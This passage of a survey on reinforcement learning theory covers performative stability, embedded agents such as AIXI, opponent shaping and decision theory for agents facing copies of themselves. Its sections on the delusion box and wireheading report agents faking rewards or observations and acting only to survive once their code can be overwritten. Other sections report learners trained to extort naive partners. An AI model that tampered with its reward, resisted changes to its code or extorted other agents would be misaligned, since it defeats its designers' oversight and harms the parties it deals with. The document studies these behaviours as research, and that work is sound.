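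Mandal proves that a simple algorithm reaches local stability without assuming anything about how the environment responds. After each deployment, the algorithm raises the probability of actions with higher value, more strongly in states that the agent visits often. It outputs an even mixture of all the deployed policies, whose local gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T deployments. That can still be slow. With 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, the largest possible return is 10, and the bound guarantees a gap of at most 1 only after about 69,000 deployments.

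Mandal uses an example generated by the AI model Fable 5 to show that global stability can fail for every mixture. An agent has to get through a chain of H stages, choosing between two actions at each. If it survives them all, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever, and otherwise it gets nothing. In world A, action 1 is always safe and action 2 is fatal with a small probability, while in world B the two actions are swapped. Once a policy is deployed, the environment becomes whichever world gives the agent a lower chance of survival under that policy.

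With 10 stages and a 20 percent risk from the unsafe action, the chances of survival are:

| Policy | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 100% | 10.7% |
| Always action 2 | 10.7% | 100% |
| Either action with equal chance at each stage | 34.9% | 34.9% |

Because the environment always responds with the worse world for the agent's policy, no policy or mixture of policies survives more than 34.9 percent of the time. In either world, the survival rates of the two fixed policies in the first two rows average 55.4 percent. So whatever worlds a mixture produces, at least one of the fixed policies would do better there by 20 percentage points or more, which means no mixture is globally stable. But if the agent switched to always taking action 1, the environment would respond with world B, and the agent's chance of survival would fall to 10.7 percent.

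Local stability doesn't capture this because it tests changes at one stage at a time, so improvements can't build on one another. One example is a mixture of two policies in which the two worlds come up equally often. One policy takes action 1 slightly more than half the time, and the other slightly less. Changing the action at one stage then helps in one world about as much as it hurts in the other, and the local gap can be arbitrarily small. Always taking action 1 changes all ten stages at once, which gains 65 points in world A and loses only 24 in world B because the gains compound. With a single stage, both averages would be 90 percent and the two kinds of stability would coincide.

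The example counts more against global stability as a goal than against RL. In this chain, choosing evenly at each stage is performatively optimal, meaning that no policy does better when deployed, but it isn't stable.

Mandal recovers approximate global stability if the transition probabilities stay within a distance δ of some fixed reference, even if they change abruptly within that range. The remaining gap is at most about γδ/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, this is 9 out of a possible 10, so the bound is very weak. Mandal also proves that with a limited number of trial runs, no algorithm can guarantee a gap below γδ/(8(1 − γ)), or about 0.01 with the same numbers. The smallest gap that an algorithm can guarantee could lie anywhere between these two bounds.

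### Tests outside small simulations

The theory is well ahead of the experiments. Bell and colleagues ran their agents on problems with a single state, as did Aryal and colleagues. Chen and Huang compared their algorithm with retraining in one simulated environment, and Mandal's 2026 results are proofs. In the grid-world tests, the researchers wrote the rule for how the other agents respond, so they could make it as smooth as the theorem required. Nobody knows how smoothly drivers respond to a car's reputation, and Mandal notes that sensitivity assumptions are hard to verify.

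A company could measure the response without any of these algorithms. In the experiment with the careful car, the developers changed the driving style from day to day, which kept other drivers from forming an expectation. They could instead use one style in one group of cities and the other style in a second group, then wait several months before comparing travel times and accidents. Drivers in each city would come to know one kind of car, so the experiment would compare whole policies. This would give far fewer data points than a daily experiment, since each city counts only once. News from one city could also still affect what drivers expect in another.

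## The agent as a part of the world it changes

The other drivers in the last section could respond to a car's software, but they could not alter it. The software sits on a computer inside the car, though, and a power surge, a faulty update or one of the car's own commands could change it. An MDP has no entry for such an event, which leads to an objection to the framework as a whole:

1. RL keeps the policy and the rule that updates it outside the transition function.
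2. A physical agent's code, sensors and reward channel lie inside the world.
3. So some of the agent's possible effects, such as damage to its own code, have no place in the model.

The first premise is true of RL's definitions. In *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, Miles (2021) points out that an MDP includes neither the policy nor the learning algorithm. RL therefore applies fully only where nothing can destroy the agent, change its sensors or motors, or corrupt its reward channel.

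The second premise is hard to deny for anything that runs on hardware, but it doesn't distinguish between parts that the standard model treats differently. In that model, sensors and the reward mechanism are already part of the environment, so a robot that covers its own camera has only changed the state. Only the code that chooses actions and learns belongs to the agent, so the conclusion follows at most for that code.

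### Moving the boundary

The usual reply is that the line between agent and environment is a modelling choice and can be moved. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) repeat Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. They argue that where an agent ends depends on the chosen frame of reference. The textbook rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* puts the boundary at the limit of the agent's absolute control, however much the agent knows about what lies beyond. By that rule, code that a power surge can scramble belongs to the environment, because the agent does not have absolute control over it.

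Moving the boundary can weaken the theoretical guarantee for an agent without changing what the agent does. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows this with an example. Suppose two situations are equally likely, and the only available action earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The learner can represent only one estimate, 0.5, for both. If the boundary makes the two situations look the same to the agent, the estimate is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If the boundary makes them look different, the estimate is wrong in both, and the same theorem guarantees only −0.5, even though the learner takes the same action and still earns 0.5 on average.

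Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, put the agent entirely inside its world. Their example world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that all follow one simple rule about their neighbours. The agent is a finite patch of the grid. They prove that if the rest of the world can affect the agent's internal cells only through the agent's input cells, then the rest of the world is a POMDP from the agent's perspective.

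A modeller can always meet that condition by counting the agent's whole surface as input. But then a collision that scrambles the agent's memory counts as an observation, and the damage counts as learning. The model covers the event, but its update rule is no longer one anybody designed.

If the modeller moves everything into the environment, agent and world become a single process that runs by itself. No policy is left to choose, so none can be optimal. The third step of the objection is too strong, because any particular effect on the agent can be modelled. But a model that still leaves something to choose must include some part of the agent that the world cannot change.

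### AIXI

The purest example of an agent outside its world is AIXI, the idealised agent that Hutter introduced in his 2000 paper together with the history-based environment. AIXI knows nothing about its environment except that some computer program generates it. It considers every program q that would have produced the observations and rewards so far, given the actions so far, and weights each by 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times its weight. At step k of a life of m steps, AIXI chooses

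a_k = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The maxima range over the agent's present and future actions, and the sums between them range over the observations and rewards that might follow each action. The last sum ranges over the programs that would produce that whole sequence.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. In AIXI's formula, each hypothesis is a program q that takes actions as inputs, so no hypothesis explains where the actions come from. The formula's maxima also assume that AIXI will choose every future action, and choose it well. AIXI can therefore consider a hammer blow after which all rewards are 0 or the world ignores its commands, but not one after which it makes worse choices.

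AIXI also can't represent its own workings or another AIXI, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI itself is not (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026).

### Alexei, Emmy and the ten-dollar bill

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and she is smaller than her world. She can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

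Each difference creates a problem for the theory. For instance, because Emmy is smaller than her world, she can't store even one fully accurate hypothesis about it, whereas Alexei can start with all of them and rule out the wrong ones. If she builds a more capable successor, she needs some assurance that it will keep her goals. If she sets up a subsystem to earn money for a larger project, it may pursue money even when that harms the project.

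The least obvious difficulty is what it means for Emmy to choose at all. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. It knows its own source code, which makes it search for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because in logic an if-sentence is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of P would make P true, and this fact is itself provable. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

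A Q-learning agent avoids this trap because it doesn't reason about its own code. It tries both bills and compares the rewards. But agents that learn about themselves can fall into a related trap. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe agents that predict their own actions along with their observations, mainly so that several such agents can predict one another. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about which universe it lives in. It may believe that any departure from its present policy would mean it lives in a universe with hardly any reward. It then never departs, so it never learns that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, in any environment, some beliefs of this kind make that policy the agent's best response. Forced exploration could correct the belief, but it could also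 lead the agent to wreck itself.

### What is proved about AIXI's failures

An obvious way to make AIXI part of its world is to have it predict its own actions by the same laws as everything else. Researchers have usually assumed without proof that this fails. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It applies one universal predictor to the whole record of actions and percepts (observations and rewards).

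Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI's predictor in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its percept. They show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the predictor never learns that the percept copies the action, and the probability it assigns to the full sequence of correct percepts falls towards 0. Ordinary AIXI's predictor doesn't have this problem. Joint AIXI also weights each hypothesis by how well it predicted the actions, so a hypothesis that predicts every percept correctly can still lose weight relative to others.

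This is weaker than the failure people had assumed. No computer program could generate the bad sequence, which Wyeth and Hutter chose as an adversary would. AIXI isn't computable either, so joint AIXI might still produce the sequence, but nobody knows whether it ever would. The predictor's probabilities can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to exactly 1 lets the predictor learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Nobody knows whether this extends to environments that involve chance.

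Other variants change more. Reflective AIXI extends the hypotheses to machines that can consult a special oracle, so the agent itself is among the hypotheses it considers. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it, partly because a program can approximate it increasingly well over time, but it assumes unlimited computation, so it's unclear how it would handle improving its own code. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy but assumes that the policy and the environment are independent. In the most extreme variant, the agent is only a string of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. This variant seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful for understanding intelligence.

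Meulemans and colleagues also build on reflective oracles but drop Self-AIXI's assumption of independence. Their theory, too, leaves unsolved how an agent could safely modify its own decision algorithm or goals.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), first consider an agent that can alter its inputs but not its own code. Everything the agent observes passes through a device they call the delusion box. With each action, the agent also supplies a small program d, and when the inner environment produces an observation o, the agent receives d(o). The initial d returns each observation unchanged.

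They compare four agents built like AIXI, which differ in what they value.

| Agent | What it values | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward it receives | Yes, to set every reward to the maximum |
| Goal seeker | Observing that a goal is reached, the sooner the better | Yes, to fake the observations |
| Prediction seeker | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make observations predictable |
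| Knowledge seeker | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

The agents have to discover the box by exploring. Let p be the probability that the reinforcement learner gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. With a maximum reward of 1, using the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if a world without a box would pay the full 1 every time. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

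p > 1/(2 − r)

With r = 0.5, that is when it is 67 percent sure.

The goal seeker will use the box even at a much lower probability that it works. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so if real success takes 10 steps and the box can fake it in 3, a probability of 2⁻⁷, or under 1 percent, is enough. The knowledge seeker doesn't use the box because the output of a program it wrote itself gives it no information about the world behind the box.

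Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best design for a general AI. But it resists the box only because its sole goal is to gain information, which makes it a poor choice for practical tasks such as cleaning a floor.

They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code as well. In the special case they analyse, the code either stays intact or is replaced by code that always gives itself a reward of 0. An optimal reinforcement learner with a box gets the full reward for exactly as long as its code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Ring and Orseau's arguments for these results are mostly informal, and the last result depends heavily on allowing only those two kinds of code.

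RL can represent the delusion box. The box is part of the environment, programming it is an ordinary action, and the history-based model includes both. The problem is that the deluded policy ranks first under this model. Designers usually rule this out by assumption. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the reward computation as external to the agent because the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily, but the box lets the agent do that.

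*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) uses causal diagrams to show how the way reward is computed determines which parts an agent gains by tampering with. If the reward depends directly on the state of the world, the agent gains by altering the reward signal or the reward function, but not by faking its observations. If the reward is computed from observations, it also gains by faking them. A designer might instead reward a cleaning robot for what it believes about the dirt, so that it gains nothing by closing its eyes. The robot may then gain by editing its beliefs.

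Majha and colleagues tested the first two cases with approximations of AIXI in grids from 7 to 20 cells wide. One special tile raised the reward signal to about 10¹⁶, and others altered the reward function or the observations. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used the tiles. The experiment shows that such agents tamper when given an opportunity, but because the researchers had put the tiles there, it gives little evidence of how easily the agents would find such an opportunity in a real machine.

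### When the world can edit the learner

Miles takes up damage to the learner itself. In his model an agent consists of a brain, a set of actions and a set of sensors. The brain is a function that takes the reward, the perceptions and the available actions, and returns an action together with the brain for the next step. The transition function now acts on agents as well as on the state:

T(state, agents, actions) = (new state, new agents)

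The environment can therefore give a robot a camera, take away its wheels, change how it learns or delete it.

In one of Miles's test problems, an agent crosses a 10 by 10 grid with a few walls and gets a reward of 1 each time it reaches the goal. One cell contains whisky. Stepping on it permanently raises the agent's exploration rate, the probability of a random move, to 0.9. Q-learning fails here because nothing marks the cell as dangerous beforehand and the agent can't undo the effect afterward. The update rule doesn't prevent this failure either, because it calculates the value of each next state as if the agent would then take the best action, even though the agent now moves at random nine times in ten.

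Moving the boundary between agent and environment solves the whisky problem in theory. The modeller can include the exploration rate in the state and treat random moves as a fault in the environment, like faulty wheels. With five actions and an exploration rate of 0.05, a command has its intended effect 96 percent of the time before the agent drinks the whisky and 28 percent of the time afterwards. This is an ordinary MDP, and an agent following its optimal policy will normally walk round the whisky. A learner would still need resets to discover that policy by trial and error.

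When Miles added a cell of coffee that brings the exploration rate back to 0.05, Q-learning learned to drink the coffee and then avoid the whisky. But it failed again when he added soap, which wipes the agent's table of Q-values. Each time the agent touches the soap, it loses whatever it had learned about soap. Moving the boundary between agent and environment helps much less here, because the table is what the agent learns with. If the modeller puts the table into the environment, something else has to remain outside and learn that losing the table is bad.

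In Miles's own algorithm, just-copy-it, the original agent makes a clone, lets the clone try the unknown change, and watches it for 1,000 steps. The original accepts the change only if the clone's average reward is higher than its own earlier average. The algorithm learned to avoid soap permanently. It usually avoided whisky too, but in one run the clone happened to do well after drinking it, so the original drank it as well. The algorithm also rejected a better camera, because the extra detail made the clone's table too large to learn within the trial.

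The algorithm has advantages that a real robot may lack. It can create and delete clones, it can sense which cells would modify it, and accidents that happen to a clone never affect its own memory. It would fail if soap wiped both memories. The model also rules out some kinds of damage, since each agent's reward channel is immutable and a sensor is either present or absent, never partly damaged.

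### A theory of the agent

Miles had to supply his own definition of an agent. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the whole field has a standard model of an environment, the MDP, but none of an agent. Q-learning doesn't count as such a model because it is one particular agent, whereas the MDP describes a whole family of problems. Abel and colleagues call this focus on environments rather than agents the environment spotlight, the first of their three dogmas.

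The second dogma is that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would rather treat learning as adaptation that never ends, which would suit a robot that may lose a sensor at any time. The third dogma is the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising an expected sum of rewards can capture every goal. They want to drop the first two dogmas but only qualify the third. A reward function can represent someone's preferences only if these satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires the person to prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them, even if the outcomes are a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

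A theory of the agent would have to explain what makes an agent the same agent after it changes. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. For example, a robot may at first only observe that a lift arrives at the third floor. Once it can work the buttons reliably, "go to the third floor" can be one of its actions. An MDP fixes the set of actions in advance, so it represents this change as a better policy for the same agent.

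Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the complaint and look to biology for an answer. On the second dogma, they point out that evolution not only optimises but also keeps producing new ways of life, many of which only have to be good enough to survive. They think the third dogma fails in a similar way, because an animal has to keep its temperature, water and food each within limits, and a single sum of rewards can't always express those limits together.

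An RL agent gets its reward from an engineer, and an animal's drives come from its body's need to stay within those limits, which evolution set. But Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution doesn't explain agency, because it can only start once there are things that maintain and copy themselves. They therefore look for the origin of agency in physics. A candle flame uses up the wax that keeps it going, whereas a bacterium uses energy to preserve itself. Their minimal model of a self-preserving system combines two chemical processes. In one, catalysts help produce each other. In the other, a by-product of those reactions assembles into a container around them. The container keeps the catalysts from drifting away, and the catalysts rebuild it when it breaks.

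In Hamidi and Deacon's model, the system itself makes and repairs the boundary between agent and world. Abel, Barreto and colleagues disagree, holding that any boundary depends on an observer's choice. Hamidi and Deacon have a good case for bacteria, but present-day robots fit the observer-dependent view better, because engineers decide where a robot's learner ends and a table of Q-values does nothing to preserve itself.

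Hamidi and Deacon admit that they have not shown how such a process would start evolution within a brain, and that their minimal agency is far from enough to explain human agency. They also don't offer a mathematical model that could replace Miles's brains and sensors, so for now an RL researcher who wanted to predict what soap does to a learner would get more help from Miles.

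## Other learners as part of the environment

In Miles's test problems, whisky or soap could change a learner. A second learner has a similar effect in a more ordinary way, because each agent learns from what the other does, as when two pricing programs compete for the same customers.

From one agent's side, such an environment keeps changing even though the rules of the game are fixed. Malenfant works this out for agents whose policies change only between episodes. Let P(s′|s, a, b) be the probability of the next state when the first agent takes action a and the second takes action b, and let π_e(b|s) be the second agent's policy in episode e. Averaging over the second agent's actions gives the transition function that the first agent faces:

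P_e(s′|s, a) = Σ_b P(s′|s, a, b) π_e(b|s)

The rewards average out in the same way. P never changes, but P_e can change whenever the second agent learns. Within one episode the first agent faces an ordinary MDP, and Malenfant proves that this MDP gives the exact return of every policy the agent might follow. Over many episodes the MDP drifts, and if the second agent is learning from the first agent's behaviour, this drift is active non-stationarity.

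### How two learners end up defecting

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these payoffs, with A's reward first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Suppose learner A cooperates with probability p and learner B with probability q, regardless of earlier rounds. A's average reward per round is 2q − p − 2, and B's is 2p − q − 2. Each learner can raise its own reward by cooperating less, so both do. If both start at 0.9 and lower their probabilities by 0.1 at each update, each learner gains 0.1 per update from its own change and loses 0.2 from the other's. After nine updates both always defect, and each learner's average reward has fallen from −1.1 to −2.

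Each update would have been an improvement if the other learner had stayed the same, which is what ordinary RL assumes about the environment.

When the game is repeated, cooperation can be stable too. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two such players earn −1 per round, and neither gains by switching strategies if it cares enough about the future. Foerster and colleagues gave their agents a memory of the previous round, which is enough to play tit-for-tat, and set γ to 0.96. Pairs of naive learners, which ignore each other's learning, still averaged −1.98 over 50 training runs.

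### Anticipating what the other will learn

Opponent shaping means choosing actions partly for their effect on how other agents will learn. In LOLA, a method from Foerster and colleagues, an agent does this by accounting for the other agents' next learning step.

A simplified game with one adjustable number per learner is enough to follow the calculation. A copies B's last move with probability k and otherwise defects, while B cooperates with probability q. A therefore cooperates with probability kq, and the average rewards are:

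- A: 2q − kq − 2
- B: 2kq − q − 2

A naive learner in A's place would lower k, because A's reward falls at rate q as k rises. But k also affects what B learns. B's reward changes with q at rate 2k − 1, so B learns to cooperate more if A copies more than half of B's moves, and less if A copies fewer than half. If B's learning rate is η, B's next step changes q by η(2k − 1).

LOLA maximises the reward A will get after B has taken that step. Write θ_A and θ_B for the two learners' adjustable numbers (here k and q), V_A and V_B for their expected returns, and δ for A's step size. A's update is then

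change in θ_A = δ [ ∂V_A/∂θ_A + η × ∂V_A/∂θ_B × ∂²V_B/∂θ_A∂θ_B ]

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary gradient, and LOLA adds the rest. In the added term, ∂V_A/∂θ_B is how much A gains when B's policy moves, and the second derivative is how strongly A's policy affects the direction in which B learns. With k, q and η all at 0.5, the sum is

−0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 1

so A copies B more often. If B learned at a rate below 1/6, the added term would be too small and A would copy less.

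The added term depends on reciprocity. When both learners ignore the past, B gains from defecting whatever A's probability is, so the second derivative is zero and LOLA also learns to defect.

In the full game, pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time. When they had to estimate the gradients from play, they averaged −1.17.

Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took every coin they could reach. LOLA learners took coins of their own colour about 80 percent of the time. This fell to about 60 percent when they had to infer the other agent's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters.

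### A whole episode as one step

LOLA looks only one update ahead and requires knowledge of how the other agent learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removes both limits by treating the other agent's learning as a larger decision problem. The state is the set of all agents' current policies, and an action is the shaping agent's choice of its next policy. The agents then play a whole episode with their policies, and the shaping agent's return from that episode is the reward for one step. The other agent updates its policy, which leads to the next state.

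This is state augmentation again. The other learner's policy is part of the state, and its learning rule is part of the transition function. The shaper can use a standard algorithm such as PPO and needs no second derivatives.

In the simplified game, A can gain more by planning over a longer horizon. Suppose B starts at q = 0.1 and learns at a rate of 0.1. A can copy all of B's moves for nine episodes, until B always cooperates. If A then copies only half of B's moves, B's gradient is zero, so B keeps cooperating. A now earns −0.5 per round, more than the −1 from mutual cooperation. B earns −2, the same as if both always defected. Game theorists call this kind of strategy extortion.

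*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that agents trained with opponent shaping commonly learn to exploit naive learners. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how the shaper starts with tit-for-tat to encourage cooperation. Two shapers trained against each other settled on something like tit-for-tat.

In the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, the shaper's state is only ten probabilities, but a neural network's policy can have millions of parameters. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) therefore describes a version in which the shaper sees a record of the previous episode instead of the policy parameters.

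### Cooperation from varied partners

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) divides current learning-aware methods into the same two families. Methods like LOLA and *LOQA* (2024) calculate how the other agent will update, while methods like that of Lu and colleagues learn over a horizon long enough to include many updates. Both families now have versions for language-model agents.

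Weis and colleagues argue that agents can learn to cooperate without either method. They trained small recurrent networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, adding 2 to each of the payoffs above, so mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed players with randomly drawn strategies, without being told which kind of player it was facing. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, whether they used a standard policy-gradient method called A2C or a new method based on prediction.

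The explanation starts with the random players, because to do well against them an agent has to work out during the game how its partner plays and adjust to it. An agent that adjusts within a game can be extorted, much as B was. When Weis and colleagues froze such an agent and trained a new A2C agent against it, the new agent earned about 1.25 per round, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

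But extortion doesn't work well between two extorters. In the simplified game, if both players start by cooperating and then copy each other with probability 0.6, the chance that either cooperates is below 1 percent after ten rounds. When Weis and colleagues paired two extorters that used the prediction method, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and further training reinforced this. Pairs of A2C extorters also cooperated more at first, but some later went back to defecting.

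Two control experiments support this explanation. Agents that trained only with other learners ended up defecting, and so did agents that were told whom they were playing. An agent that knows its partner's strategy from the start doesn't need to infer it during play, so the partner has less learning to shape.

### When everyone tries to shape everyone

LOLA assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. As a result, LOLA agents can move away from a point where both would otherwise settle.

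A learner could instead assume that the other agent uses LOLA. But if the other agent makes the same change, this assumption is false too, and the problem recurs at each higher level. Foerster and colleagues tested one further level. The table gives the average reward per round for the learner named in each row.

| | Against naive | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
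| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

LOLA did best against both opponents, so in this game no player gains from going a level higher. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one game and gradient-based learners. Foerster and colleagues expect that other search methods might find ways to exploit LOLA.

An agent could instead keep a list of hypotheses about the other agent's policy and learn which is right. This works only if the other agent's true policy is on the list, a condition called a grain of truth. The regress makes this condition hard to meet. A's best policy depends on A's list of hypotheses about B. If B adds that policy to its own list, B's best policy may change to one that is missing from A's list. Adding the new policy to A's list can change A's best policy again.

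### Agents that predict themselves

Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence (Meulemans and colleagues, November 2025) solves this problem in theory for idealised agents. It proves that there is a predictor that can predict programs that use the same predictor. The predictor avoids paradoxes by randomising. For example, if a program always does the opposite of what the predictor predicts, a consistent prediction is 50 percent for each action.

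In this theory, a universe λ is a rule that generates the whole record of an agent's life, its own actions included. Like AIXI, the agent gives more weight w(λ) to simpler hypotheses. When it considers an action a after a history h, it first updates the weights as if it had just seen itself take a. Then it predicts its next percept e:

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) λ(e | h, a)

AIXI's weights would depend only on h. Here the choice of a matters too, since other agents may run similar programs.

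If the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth even though the other agents keep learning. The expected total prediction error over the agent's whole life is at most −log₂ w(λ) bits, where w(λ) is the weight the agent initially gives the true universe λ. If that weight is one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games where every agent sees all actions, such agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. The proof also requires that each agent's beliefs give every action some chance of occurring.

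The equilibrium is subjective because the agents' beliefs may still be wrong about the results of actions nobody takes. If all the agents start with the same beliefs and know their own payoffs, the outcome also comes close to an objective equilibrium, which accounts for the real similarities between the agents. Without such conditions, the result rules out very little, because agents that must also learn their rewards can hold the self-confirming beliefs described in the previous section.

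### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and knows this. With only one round, neither player has time to shape the other. In Meulemans and colleagues' version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each payoff is 3 higher than the one Foerster and colleagues use.

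Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. The agent's choice can't affect the copy's, so the probability r that the copy cooperates is the same whichever action the agent takes. Cooperating earns 2r in expectation, and defecting earns 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r. Defecting is better by 1 for every r, so the agent should defect. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1.

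In evidential decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by what it should expect after learning that it has taken that action. The agent gets 2 if it cooperates, because its copy also cooperates, and 1 if it defects, because its copy also defects, so it should cooperate.

The agent may be unsure whether it faces a copy. Let α be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise the partner cooperates with probability r regardless of what the agent does. The evidential values are:

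- cooperate: 2α + (1 − α) × 2r
- defect: α + (1 − α)(1 + 2r)

The first exceeds the second by 2α − 1, so the agent should cooperate if α is above one half.

α can rise as the agents play more rounds. In one of Meulemans and colleagues' examples, two copies start out unsure whether they are copies and care only about the current round. α begins at 0.1, and a randomly drawn policy would defect in all of the first three rounds with probability 0.13 and in all of the first four with probability 0.07. Both agents defect at first. Because they keep making the same move, α rises to 0.46 after three rounds and 0.61 after four, so they cooperate from the fifth round onwards. If α starts too low, they defect forever, which is also an equilibrium.

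Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should start high, because a universe with two copies of one program takes less code to describe than a universe with two different programs.

### The objection to the evidential answer

Causal decision theorists object that evidential reasoning confuses evidence of a good outcome with a cause of it. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for liquorice and heart disease. Refusing liquorice would suggest that a person lacks the gene, but it wouldn't protect their heart. Similarly, they argue, an agent's cooperation is evidence that its copy cooperates but doesn't cause the copy to do so, and the agent gets 1 point less by cooperating, whatever the copy does.

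Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal reasoning suits an agent that acts on a system from outside. The deliberation of an agent inside the universe is one of the processes that the universe's laws produce, so the agent makes worse predictions if it ignores what its own choice reveals.

The reply is strong for exact copies. If both players run the same deterministic program on the same input, one can't defect while the other cooperates, so neither can get the payoff of 3. Even causal reasoning would recommend cooperation to a designer writing a program for both players, because the designer's decision causes both moves. In the earlier terms, cooperation is performatively optimal and defection is performatively stable. The remaining dispute is whether the running program should reason as its designer would. The evidential answer is riskier for players that are only similar. If they make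 the same move with probability s whichever move the agent chooses, cooperating has the higher evidential value only when s is above 3/4, and an agent that overestimates s may cooperate with a defector and get 0.

An ordinary agent that treats itself as separate from its environment can also cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that believes its environment copies its moves, and so expects its own cooperation to cause the other player to cooperate. It acts like the evidential agent, but its causal belief is false.

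### From idealised agents to trained ones

The proofs concern agents that no computer can run. They also assume that all the agents use the same predictor, and Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for some of the agreement between the agents. The researchers say that practical approximations will probably violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they leave open how much of the benefit would remain.

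The prediction method that Weis and colleagues tested is one such approximation. A single network learns to predict its agent's own actions, observations and rewards. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, then shifts its predicted behaviour slightly towards moves with higher simulated returns. If a move scores 10 points more than the alternative, its odds rise by about 11 percent. After each batch of 20,000 games, the researchers retrain the network from scratch on all the games so far. The network thus learns to predict the improved behaviour, and the agent then improves on that.

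Weis and colleagues prove that this process has resting points under certain conditions, for instance if the agents may randomise over networks, but they don't prove that training reaches one. With a perfect predictive model, a resting point corresponds to a subjective embedded equilibrium.

Their experiment is good evidence that adapting to varied partners can lead to cooperation, at least between two small networks in one simple game. It is much weaker evidence for evidential reasoning, because the A2C agents also learned to cooperate with each other, even though they had no model that predicted their own actions. A single round between trained copies would test evidential reasoning better, because it would leave no time for extortion or reciprocity.

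## When actions change the reward function

Opponent shaping changes what another agent does but not its payoffs. A person who talks to an assistant every day, however, may come to want different things, and many systems derive their reward from what people want.

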